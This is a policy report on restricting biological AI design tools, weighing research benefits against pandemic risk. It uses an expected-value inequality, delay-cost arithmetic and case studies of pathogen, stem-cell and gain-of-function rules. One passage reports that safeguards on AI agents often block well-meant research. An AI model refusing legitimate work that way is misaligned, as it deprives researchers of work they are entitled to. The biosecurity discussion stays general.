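# Weighing research benefits against catastrophic biological risk in decisions on biological AI tools

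## The tools, the proposed restrictions and the two kinds of stake

Biological design tools are AI models, trained on biological data, that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. Biologists use them to predict protein shapes, look for new drugs and vaccines and, more recently, write complete genomes for simple viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the same abilities could help someone deliberately start a pandemic, so research institutes, officials and some developers have proposed or adopted restrictions. A restriction is any rule or developer's choice that limits who can use a tool, what data it is trained on or what it will answer.

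Restrictions delay some research and prevent some entirely, and most of the people who would have benefited never learn what they lost. But a restriction may also prevent a rare event that could kill a very large number of people. It is hard to judge whether this protection justifies the lost benefits, because both are hard to measure.

### What the tools do

AlphaFold, the most familiar tool, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids. Biologists want the shape because it largely determines what the protein can bind to. Later tools design new proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how RFdiffusion generates protein structures that meet set requirements, such as attaching to a chosen target. ESM3, a language model for protein sequences, produced a working fluorescent protein that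 was only 58% identical to its nearest known relative. Evo 2 works on DNA, and its developers trained it on about nine trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. Researchers have used it and its predecessor to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and laboratory tests of those designs yielded 16 working phages.

The tools produce only designs, and many fail when somebody makes them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that the tools still speed up research, because testing their designs takes much less time than producing designs by hand. On the risks, Chan and colleagues report that no published study has yet used AI to design a human pathogen and then confirmed the design in the laboratory.

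The same ability can have both useful and harmful applications. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict which viral variants would escape existing immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. In its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the research organisation RAND gives the prediction of immune-evading mutations as an example of what put several tools in its category of highest concern.

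General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which companies train mainly on text. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) treated LLMs and biological design tools as separate classes of risk, and most writers have kept the division. The usual worry about chatbots is that they could walk a novice through what experts already know. Halstead's essay for the research organisation GovAI, *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, warns that some design tools could instead help experts advance the scientific frontier, making possible a deadlier attack than existing knowledge allows.

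Design tools are also harder to govern than chatbots. A few companies build the leading chatbots, while many research groups in many countries build design tools, fairly cheaply, and customarily publish them for anyone to download. Regulators can identify a powerful chatbot by the computing power used to train it, but Halstead thinks computing power is a much less reliable guide to the danger of a design tool. Design tools are harder to test too. A tester can check a chatbot's answer against what experts know, but confirming that a tool had designed a dangerous new virus might require making the virus.

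That division has become less clear. AI agents, which are LLMs that plan and carry out tasks with other software, can now operate design tools, so people without programming skills can use them by giving instructions in plain English. Bengio and colleagues find little research on how much this widens access or how it affects overall risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from a consortium of AI companies, focuses on tools that contribute materially to design and engineering and leaves out most tools for interpretation or quality control.

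### Four ways to restrict a tool

A developer can leave data out of training. The teams behind Evo 2 and the downloadable version of ESM3 excluded certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens to make the models poor at the most concerning tasks. This also makes the models less useful to virologists with legitimate questions. The protection weakens once a developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because other people can then train it further.

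Under managed access, only vetted users can use a tool or dataset. Google DeepMind lets selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a target. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, has published a framework for managed access. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* lists the framework's elements as risk levels, tiers of access and ways to verify that a user is legitimate. One proposal would extend tiered access to the most sensitive pathogen data.

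Refusals and filters act on each request. A developer can train a model to decline questions about dangerous viruses, or run separate software that screens what users ask and what the model returns. These safeguards suit companies that keep a model on their own servers, but are much less suited to design tools, since a user who has downloaded a model can remove the filter.

A developer can also withhold a model entirely and only describe it in a paper. Teams do this for commercial reasons as well as for safety, so the number of unreleased models would be a poor measure of how cautious developers are.

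Some safeguards don't restrict the tools. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and Halstead recommends that governments make this mandatory. Screening has its own drawbacks, but it doesn't limit what researchers may compute.

### How things stand in late 2026

Most biological AI models have no restrictions. In the newest count, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the research institute Epoch AI found 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% have any documented safeguard. The share is 95% among the leading general-purpose LLMs included in the count and 1.4%, or about 17 models, among the rest. An earlier survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found safeguards on 3% of 375 tools, so the overall share has hardly changed.

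Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the entries from published papers, and its staff checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, so any remaining errors are probably safeguards that the search missed. The count includes few of the models that drug companies build for their own use, and it does not measure whether safeguards work. Halstead notes that most biological tools present limited risks, so a low share with safeguards is not alarming in itself, and it matters more whether the few riskier tools have them.

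The best evidence on those few tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND built with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools in detail and rated 13 Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, for case-by-case follow-up. Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5% of the highest-risk tools were fully open source, which fits 8 of the 13. With so few tools, changing one rating would move that share by several percentage points. Bengio and colleagues also say the top rating reflects both dangerous capabilities and accessibility, so the definition of the category accounts for some of the openness among Red tools.

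Another result from the same index avoids that problem. Chan and colleagues report its finding that misuse-relevant capability and accessibility were not correlated across the tools, which means developers were not restricting the more dangerous tools more tightly. RAND calls existing assessments mostly static and is building a continuously updated successor.

The British government has meanwhile put money into biological defence. On 24 October 2026 it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that it is still setting up. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant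 models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the lab as part of a £165 million initiative, whose other £65 million will go to surveillance and to countermeasures for priority pathogens.

The announcement does not give the lab power to restrict a tool. The companies' "trusted access" is still a form of managed access, in which approved scientists get more access than the public. If the lab succeeds, it will also make an attack less damaging, which would reduce the value of every restriction meant to prevent one.

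### The two stakes in one inequality

The benefits of open tools are diffuse, made up of small gains spread over many researchers and patients. Epoch AI found 253 models that teams had adapted from another team's model, 58 of them from a single protein language model, ESM-2. A typical adaptation might save a laboratory some months of work or improve one step in the search for a drug. These gains are likely, because researchers make them all the time, and a restriction often only delays them while a team waits for approval or does the experiment a slower way. The feared harm is a single event that is improbable in any given year but could be larger than all the gains that a restriction held back.

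To compare the two, an analyst needs a rule for uncertain outcomes. The usual one is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. A ticket with a 1-in-100 chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5, although nobody who buys it ever receives £5. Applied to restrictions, the rule gives a simple test. A restriction pays if

p × e × H > D + L + A

Here p is the probability of a biological catastrophe in any one year, e is the share of that probability that the restriction removes, and H is the harm the catastrophe would do. On the right, D is the delay cost, which is the benefit lost because results arrive later; L is the benefit lost for good; and A is the cost of administration, such as checking users and running filters. D and L together make up the forgone benefit. Since p is a yearly figure, D, L and A have to be yearly too.

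Comparing the two sides also requires a common unit, because a catastrophe mostly kills people while slower research often leaves people ill for longer. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. A year in health rated half as good counts as half a QALY, and a death counts as the loss of the QALYs the person would otherwise have lived. Administering the restrictions costs money, so an analyst must also decide how much money a QALY is worth.

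The figures in this example are invented to show how the test works and are not estimates. Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000, that a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and that each death costs 30 QALYs. H is then 300 million QALYs. If the restriction removes a tenth of the probability, the left side is 30,000 QALYs a year. Suppose also that the restriction delays one new drug a year by a year, and that each drug would have given 50,000 patients 0.2 QALYs each in that time. D is then 10,000 QALYs, and if L and A are small, the restriction clearly does more good than harm. If p is instead 1 in 10,000, the left side falls to 3,000 QALYs and the same restriction does more harm than good. The two sides are equal when p is 1 in 3,000, which is the break-even value.

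Much of the disagreement over the test comes from its form. The left side is a product, so a tenfold error in any one term makes the whole side wrong by the same factor. There is no series of past catastrophes from which to calculate p, so estimates rely on forecasters' judgement. The term e must be a net figure, which falls when users switch to an unrestricted tool and when the restriction slows people working on defences. It must also cover the same catastrophes as p. A restriction on design tools might prevent a large share of the attacks that depend on those tools but only a very small share of all biological catastrophes, which include natural pandemics.

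Expected value is open to dispute as a decision rule. It treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10 million deaths as equal to the certain loss of 10,000 lives. Some people would give more weight to avoiding the catastrophe, because a society might not recover from it. Others object to imposing certain losses on patients to avoid a catastrophe whose probability nobody can check.

### Who leans which way, and why

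Those who lean towards restriction tend to stress the size of H and the need to act early. The most prominent recent example is RAND, whose researchers proposed nine measures in August 2026, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The measures include protecting the same biological tools and datasets that contribute to current medical advances. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, says in the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows how fast the technology will advance or who will try to exploit it first, but that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now".

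Many who lean towards openness are the scientists who build and use the tools. Universities produce most of the publicly documented models, and their researchers expect to download, check and adapt what colleagues publish. Supporters of openness can argue that, in the inequality, D and L are larger than they look and that e is small because so many tools are already public. Interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) provide some evidence that restrictions hinder research. They suggest that the safeguards on LLM agents often block well-meant use, though they cannot establish how much research was lost. Sceptics also doubt that p is high, and some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues point to the difficulty of obtaining equipment and regulated materials and of doing the laboratory work.

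A third argument is that the AI that could raise biological risks can also help to prevent them. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs make this argument, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. It is a stronger reason to give the tools to people who work on defence than to give them to everyone, and Google DeepMind itself limits AlphaProteo to selected researchers.

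Few of the organisations in this debate take either extreme position. NTI, which reported the complaints about safeguards, also promotes managed access. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which helped to identify the 13 Red tools, has advised the British government to begin with voluntary commitments, because the risks and possible remedies were not yet understood well enough to give a regulatory framework the right scope. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants governance to focus on a narrow set of high-consequence risks, such as new pathogen variants that could start pandemics. A narrow restriction keeps D and L small because it does not affect most researchers. But most of the Red tools were already fully open when the assessors rated them, which limits how large e can be.

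## What it costs when medical progress arrives later

A restriction that holds up a new drug for a year does less damage than one that stops the drug altogether. The inequality keeps the two apart as D, the delay cost, and L, the benefit lost for good, but economists calculate both in the same way. They multiply the good a treatment does each year by the number of years for which patients go without it:

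loss = B × T

B is the treatment's yearly benefit once it is in ordinary use, measured in lives, QALYs or money. T is the length of the delay or, if the treatment never arrives, how long patients would have used it before a better one replaced it.

Suppose a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year. Delaying it by two years would lose 2,000 lives, and going without it for 30 years would lose 30,000. An analyst who cannot tell whether a blocked project is permanently stopped or only postponed can therefore be wrong by a factor of 15, even with a perfect estimate of B.

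The formula still holds when uptake is slow. If doctors take five years to adopt the treatment fully, a two-year delay shifts the whole adoption curve back by two years, and the total loss is still two years of benefit at the full rate. The formula goes wrong when the need is temporary, as in an epidemic, because the worst may be over before the treatment arrives. It also understates the loss when later treatments build on the delayed one, since they are delayed too.

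The choice of unit also matters, because a count of lives treats a death at 90 and a death in infancy as equal. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, a modelling study, estimates that 50 years of vaccination against 14 diseases averted 154 million deaths, 146 million of them among children under five, and that each life saved brought an average of 66 years of full health. At the average rate over that period, a one-year delay would mean about 3 million more deaths and the loss of over 200 million years of full health. A treatment for people near the end of life could save as many lives but add only a small fraction of the healthy years.

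To value health in money, economists often use the value of a statistical life-year, which they infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* calculates the benefit of vaccination both with each country's own value and with one global average. With national values, a year of life usually counts for more in a rich country than in a poor one, which many people find unacceptable in a decision about a global risk.

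In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel used this kind of valuation to estimate that a permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans. That figure covers the whole stream of benefits, so to estimate the cost of delay, an analyst has to convert it to a yearly value using a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less. At 3%, the stream is worth roughly $15 billion a year, so each year of delay would cost about that much.

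### Large losses without visible victims

Most research with a biological design tool is a long way from a treatment, and most drug programmes fail, so the analyst also multiplies by the chance of success to find the expected loss. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a tool saves three months on a programme with a 10% chance of producing the treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year. The expected loss from taking the tool away is 0.1 × 0.25 × 1,000, or 25 lives, per programme, and 25,000 lives over 1,000 such programmes.

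Nobody could identify any of those 25,000 people. In about 900 of the programmes the treatment fails anyway, so the three-month delay harms no patients. In the other 100, some patients die of their disease during the delay, as earlier patients did, and their doctors have no reason to connect the deaths with a rule about software. Each research team knows only that its work took a little longer.

If companies started 1,000 such programmes every year, the 25,000 lives would be a yearly figure and would count directly towards D. At 10 QALYs a life, D would be 250,000 QALYs, more than eight times the 30,000 QALYs a year protected in the earlier invented example. But that total assumes that the restriction slows every programme. If only one programme in a hundred needs the restricted function, D falls to 2,500 QALYs, and the restriction protects far more than it loses through delay. The assumption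 that 100 successful drugs would each save 1,000 lives a year is also generous.

### What drug regulation has cost

Drug regulation offers the longest record of a government trading speed for safety. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the time limit on decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

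To see whether the law had caused the fall, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, modeled how many new drugs the industry would have introduced without it. Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies actually introduced.

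Peltzman then used prices and market shares to estimate the value of the missing drugs in consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's worth to buyers exceeds what they pay. The new drugs of a typical year before the law gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year, against $9.9 million for those of a typical year after it. Because drugs stay on sale for many years, he treated the $42 million gap as a permanent yearly loss and discounted it at 10%, which gave a loss of $420 million for each year the law was in force. After allowing for buyers who discover that a drug doesn't work, he put the loss at $300 million to $400 million, in a market worth about $5 billion a year. Even on assumptions unfavorable to the older drugs, the law saved buyers only about $139 million a year in wasted spending, and $56 million once he allowed for the decline in sales of useless drugs.

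These sums describe drugs that companies never marketed, so they belong to L rather than D. They are also uncertain, because Peltzman had only 15 years of data for a model with three explanatory variables. He asked readers to treat the results as orders of magnitude. A comparison with Britain supports him. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. But his main estimate concerns money wasted on useless drugs, and he dealt with unusually harmful ones elsewhere, so it does not measure the 1962 law's value as protection against another thalidomide.

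Critics in the 1970s called the slowdown the "drug lag". The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, reports a steeper fall, from an average of 50 new drugs a year in 1955–60 to 17 in 1965–70. Its starting period includes the 1959 peak of 63 new drugs and leaves out the low of 27 just before the law passed.

Peltzman also found that the law had cut useful and useless drugs by roughly the same proportion, and he concluded that a simple quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect. This result may matter more for design tools, because a restriction on them could fail in the same way if it reduces all research instead of mainly the dangerous part.

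The United States later sped up drug review through the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, the first of which Congress passed in 1992. Under these acts, companies pay fees and the FDA works to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate the value of the faster decisions. They put the combined gain to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated the loss at no more than 56,000 life-years, assuming for this upper limit that the acts had caused every safety withdrawal since they began and that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

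The gain is at least two and a half times the loss, which is strong evidence that faster review was worth having. However, the life-years are converted from money rather than counted directly from patients who lived longer, and the loss leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Philipson and Sun give a narrower margin in a related paper, with gains of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. At the unfavourable end of both ranges, the gain exceeds the safety cost by only $1.4 billion.

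The comparison with design tools is imperfect because the FDA could take a harmful drug off the market, which limited the losses from hurried decisions.

Each clinical trial involves the same trade-off. A trial can pass a useless drug or fail a good one, and making one error rarer makes the other more common unless the trial gets bigger. By convention, statisticians hold the chance of passing a useless drug to 2.5% and often accept a 20% chance of failing a good one. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked instead for the threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients, using American data on the death and disability each disease causes.

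The working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) estimates the best statistical threshold for approving a drug for each of several diseases. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times as permissive as the convention. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the convention. A looser threshold suits fatal, untreatable illnesses because patients lose little by taking a drug that doesn't work and a great deal by missing one that does. The result depends on how the analyst weighs side effects against the disease, and Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that dying patients and a drug company's shareholders would weigh them differently.

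A filter on a design tool can make the same two errors: refusing an honest biologist or answering a dangerous request. The reasoning of Isakov and colleagues would favor a strict filter where misuse could do enormous harm and a lenient one where the worst outcome is minor and the research is valuable.

### What a month of vaccination was worth

COVID-19 vaccines are the case where a short delay would have done the most harm. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the epidemic to officially reported COVID-19 deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. The estimate was 19.8 million when they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, instead of reported deaths.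 That is an average of 1.2 million to 1.65 million deaths averted per month.

Both totals depend on a hypothetical year without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have mixed, and the virus would have spread, as in the real 2021, when many governments lifted their controls because people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, some governments would surely have kept those controls, and fewer people would have died. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this but say they made no adjustment because nobody can predict how governments would have responded.

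*Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most prominent lower estimate. Ioannidis and colleagues object that earlier studies often make strong modelling assumptions and omit some of the uncertainty. They estimate that vaccination averted 2.5 million deaths up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 million to 4.0 million, or one death for every 5,400 doses, as HealthDay (2025) reported. Spread evenly over those 46 months, that is about 54,000 lives a month, roughly one-thirtieth of the higher figure from Watson and colleagues. An even spread understates the early months, when far fewer people had any immunity, but it cannot explain a gap that size, since the total is lower even though it covers a much longer period.

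The benefit also depends on the age of the people saved. *Covid vaccines saved millions of lives, mostly of older people* (2025) quotes the same study's key points, which put the gain at 15 million life-years. This is about six years for each death averted, compared with 58 for each life saved by childhood vaccination.

Even by the low estimate, every month of delay causes a large loss. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper that returns to the 1973 study, estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had greater net benefits than any earlier case. But that was an extreme case, with one product, a worldwide need and thousands of deaths a day. A month's delay to an ordinary cancer drug does far less harm, and a month lost in an early research project does less still.

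### From the design tool to the patient

A design tool helps near the beginning of a long process. Researchers choose a target in the body, design a molecule for it, test the molecule in the laboratory and in animals, and then run trials in people, usually in three phases. A regulator reviews the results. Manufacturers then have to make enough of the drug, and doctors and patients have to be willing to use it.

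Trials were not always the slow part of drug development. Peltzman used an estimate that, before 1962, a new drug took about two years to get from first clinical tests to approval. By the mid-1970s, according to the Cato Institute, development took the better part of a decade. Design can take up little of that time, even for the COVID-19 vaccines, which companies produced far faster. Moderna settled its vaccine's sequence by mid-January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published, though it drew on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Companies and governments spent those eleven months on testing, manufacturing and review, and a better design tool could have saved only a few days.

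Delays continued after COVID-19 vaccines were authorised. Watson and colleagues estimated that another 599,300 people would have lived if every country had fully vaccinated 40% of its eligible population by the end of 2021, the target set by the World Health Organization. In low-income countries, reaching that target would have more than doubled the number of deaths averted. Poor supply and reluctance to be vaccinated held those countries back.

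In the delay formula, a month saved at the beginning counts as much as a month saved at the end. If the design stage takes three months less and every later stage takes as long as before, the patient gets the drug three months sooner, whether the whole process lasts two years or twelve. The saving disappears only when candidates have to queue at a later stage. A company with money for ten trials and fifteen candidates waiting gains no time from a sixteenth. So the 25 lives in the earlier illustration are an upper limit for a time saving of three months, and the actual figure could be close to zero for a team whose work joins a long queue.

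Insilico Medicine, a drug company built around generative AI, provides one of the best-documented examples of a shorter design stage. Its scientists reported in 2024 that they had gone from finding a target to naming a candidate drug in about 18 months. Companies commonly allow several years for this. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. In June 2025 they published a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose breathed out more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo breathed out slightly less.

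Those who expect large gains can say that AI cut perhaps two years from the process and that the molecule then worked as hoped. A sceptic can answer that the trial came more than four years after the candidate was named in early 2021, and was too short and too small to settle whether the drug works. The 18-month figure also comes from the company itself, and the drug is its showpiece. Because the drug is a small molecule designed with chemistry software, it is only indirect evidence about the protein and genome tools that most proposed restrictions concern.

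A better tool might help patients more by raising a programme's chance of success than by saving time. In the running illustration, raising that chance from 10% to 11% is worth 0.01 × 30,000, or 300 lives, if the treatment would otherwise be lost for 30 years. That is twelve times the value of saving three months. The estimate is too high if a rival company would have found a similar drug a few years later, but even if failure delayed the treatment by only five years, the gain would be 50 lives, twice that from saving three months.

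There is little evidence on how often AI-discovered drugs succeed in trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase I, the small first trials that mainly test safety, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% passed phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug benefits patients. That is close to the usual rate, and the number of drugs was small. So far this suggests that AI produces molecules that people tolerate well, but gives little sign that it picks better ways to treat a disease. Most drugs fail for lack of benefit, so picking better treatments would be worth much more.

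Research output is growing faster than the evidence on patients. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, cites a Stanford University count of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024. Publication counts are a poor measure of new treatments, and treatments that began with those papers would not reach patients for years. Jedlička also describes systems that combine AI with laboratory robots and run experiments themselves. These could speed up laboratory testing as well as design, which would strengthen the case for large gains, but trials in people would still take as long as they do now.

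## What earlier restrictions did to research

The delay formula depends on how long a restriction will delay work and whether anybody will finish that work later, both of which are hard to know in advance. Researchers have studied two earlier American restrictions on biology by comparing the affected work with similar work that the rules didn't cover. Both comparisons count published papers, so they measure lost research rather than the effect on health.

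### Rules on dangerous pathogens

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the American rules to 1995, when an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law stopped him from owning them. Congress responded in 1996 with an act that led to a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat, and to controls on sending them between laboratories.

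After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress tightened the rules twice. The USA PATRIOT Act barred several groups from possessing select agents, including many people with criminal convictions and most citizens of countries the US government considered supporters of terrorism. A 2002 act required laboratories to register and their staff to pass a security check.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not on the list. They calculated how many papers scientists published for every million dollars of American research money. Morse gives the averages:

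| Organism | Papers per $1 million before the laws | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, so the rules do not account for all of the increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola. This adjustment is illustrative and was not part of the study.

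Even the adjusted figures are probably too high, because federal money for biodefence grew in the same years. The main institute funding it spent $200 million in 2001 and an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004. When a budget grows that fast, some of the money goes on buildings and equipment, new teams take time to learn the work, and papers appear years after the grants, so papers per dollar would have fallen even without new rules. The comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot remove this effect, because the government meant the extra money for threats such as anthrax and Ebola.

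Dias and colleagues found that the yearly numbers of papers, authors and newcomers rose for both pathogens after the restrictions. Contrary to their expectation, the research did not become concentrated in a few powerful institutions. However, authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but less common for anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, so the rules may have discouraged some cooperation on work that posed little danger.

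Anthrax research grew under the restriction, but on a much larger budget. With a fixed budget, a 3.7-fold rise in cost per paper would have left researchers with about a quarter as many papers. Anyone who cites this case as proof that restrictions do little harm to research has to explain who would provide the extra money for users of design tools.

The rules cost some institutions more than others. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) asked researchers, safety officers, companies and public laboratories about these costs. Many universities could limit the expense by confining the most dangerous pathogens to a few rooms and a few people. Public health and veterinary laboratories often test for many diseases in one shared space, so they would have had to put nearly all their staff through the security programme, and many gave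 up their registration instead. Contract research companies raised their fees, which the government mostly paid.

The restrictions also reduced opportunities for foreign scientists and trainees. A security check took one to a few months for an American citizen and could take much longer for a foreigner, whose records were harder to obtain. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay people who were waiting for clearance. Several institutions closed or sharply reduced their programmes for visiting scientists, which had been one way to learn the techniques.

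Berger and colleagues also show how a delay can become a permanent loss. Research grants run for a fixed time, and a team can carry only limited funds into the next year. If a new employee spends the first months waiting for clearance, the team may miss its targets and run out of money before finishing the work. Some scientists moved to subjects that needed no permit.

The number of registered facilities fell from over 400 at the end of 2012 to 347 in January 2015, after the government added stricter rules for the most dangerous agents. This decline fits what the laboratories reported, although some may have closed or merged for other reasons. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and could not tell how common each problem was. They found little or no numerical data on the scientists and knowledge the field lost, so an analyst cannot take a figure for L from this case.

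### Limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines, or self-renewing cultures, that already existed. They could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but a laboratory that also did federally funded work had to keep the two physically separate. Like many proposals for biological design tools, the policy made some research harder without forbidding it.

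Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the papers that cited them each year, separating those from American teams from the rest. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001, but the funding rules for RNA interference did not change. If American teams fell behind foreign ones only in stem-cell research, the 2001 change in funding rules was the most likely cause.

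American output in 2001 was about 51% lower than the comparison predicted. The shortfall was nearly 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By the end of that period, it was no longer statistically clear. Most of the 2001 papers must have come from work that began before the August announcement. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, stopped evaluating stem-cell proposals. A restriction can evidently slow research before its terms are known.

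The recovery restored the yearly rate of work but did not replace the papers missing from earlier years. As an illustration, if American teams would have produced the same amount in each of the seven years, the shortfalls add up to about 2.9 years of output. If the teams resumed where they had stopped, their later results would also arrive up to three years late.

Patients may have lost less than that, because foreign teams could reach the same results first. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries generally increased their commitment to the field. Furman and colleagues measured the United States' position relative to other countries, so their figures do not measure how much the world lost. If foreign teams sped up in response to the American policy, the figures also overstate how far American research fell.

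The results also depend on the comparison. When Furman and colleagues used neighbouring papers in the same journals instead of RNA interference, they got similar results. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells, a clear gap appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this comparison unsuitable because scientists could easily switch between the two kinds of stem-cell research, and the policy probably led some to do so. If so, related research replaced some of the missing work, and the loss depends on how useful that research was.

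The best-funded scientists recovered first. Output fell by an average of about 33% at the 25 leading American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities had almost fully recovered after 2003, while the others had only partly recovered by 2007. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Few universities could do that, and state governments were slow to help. New Jersey became the first state to pay out research grants in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

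Working with foreign partners also helped scientists get around the restriction. The number of papers that American scientists wrote with colleagues abroad fell in 2001 but showed no effect afterwards, while the number with only American authors declined much more. This option was open to scientists who already had money or contacts, but much less so to newcomers at ordinary universities.

### Paused virus experiments

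The third case is smaller and has no comparison group. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu in government laboratories, the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or harmful. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* applied to influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses.

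HHS, the American health department, reported that NIH at first identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the scientists in charge to assess their own work. Discover magazine later put the number of studies that lost funding at 21. The pause lasted until 19 December 2017, when a new framework for reviewing proposals replaced it, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Officials had still not decided what to do about a handful of influenza and MERS studies, according to *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

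If only a handful remained undecided, officials or the scientists had presumably settled the other cases by exempting, changing or dropping the work. The 21 projects were therefore probably not all stopped for three years. Influenza researchers had also observed a voluntary moratorium from January 2012 to February 2013. An American laboratory that stopped for both pauses would have lost more than four of the six years from 2012 to 2017.

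The value of the lost time is even harder to estimate. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reviews the dispute over the experiments that led to the moratorium. In these experiments, scientists made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the results would help health authorities spot dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics doubted these benefits and feared that an accident or an attacker could cause a pandemic. In the delay formula, B is therefore as disputed as T, and some critics would put B close to zero.

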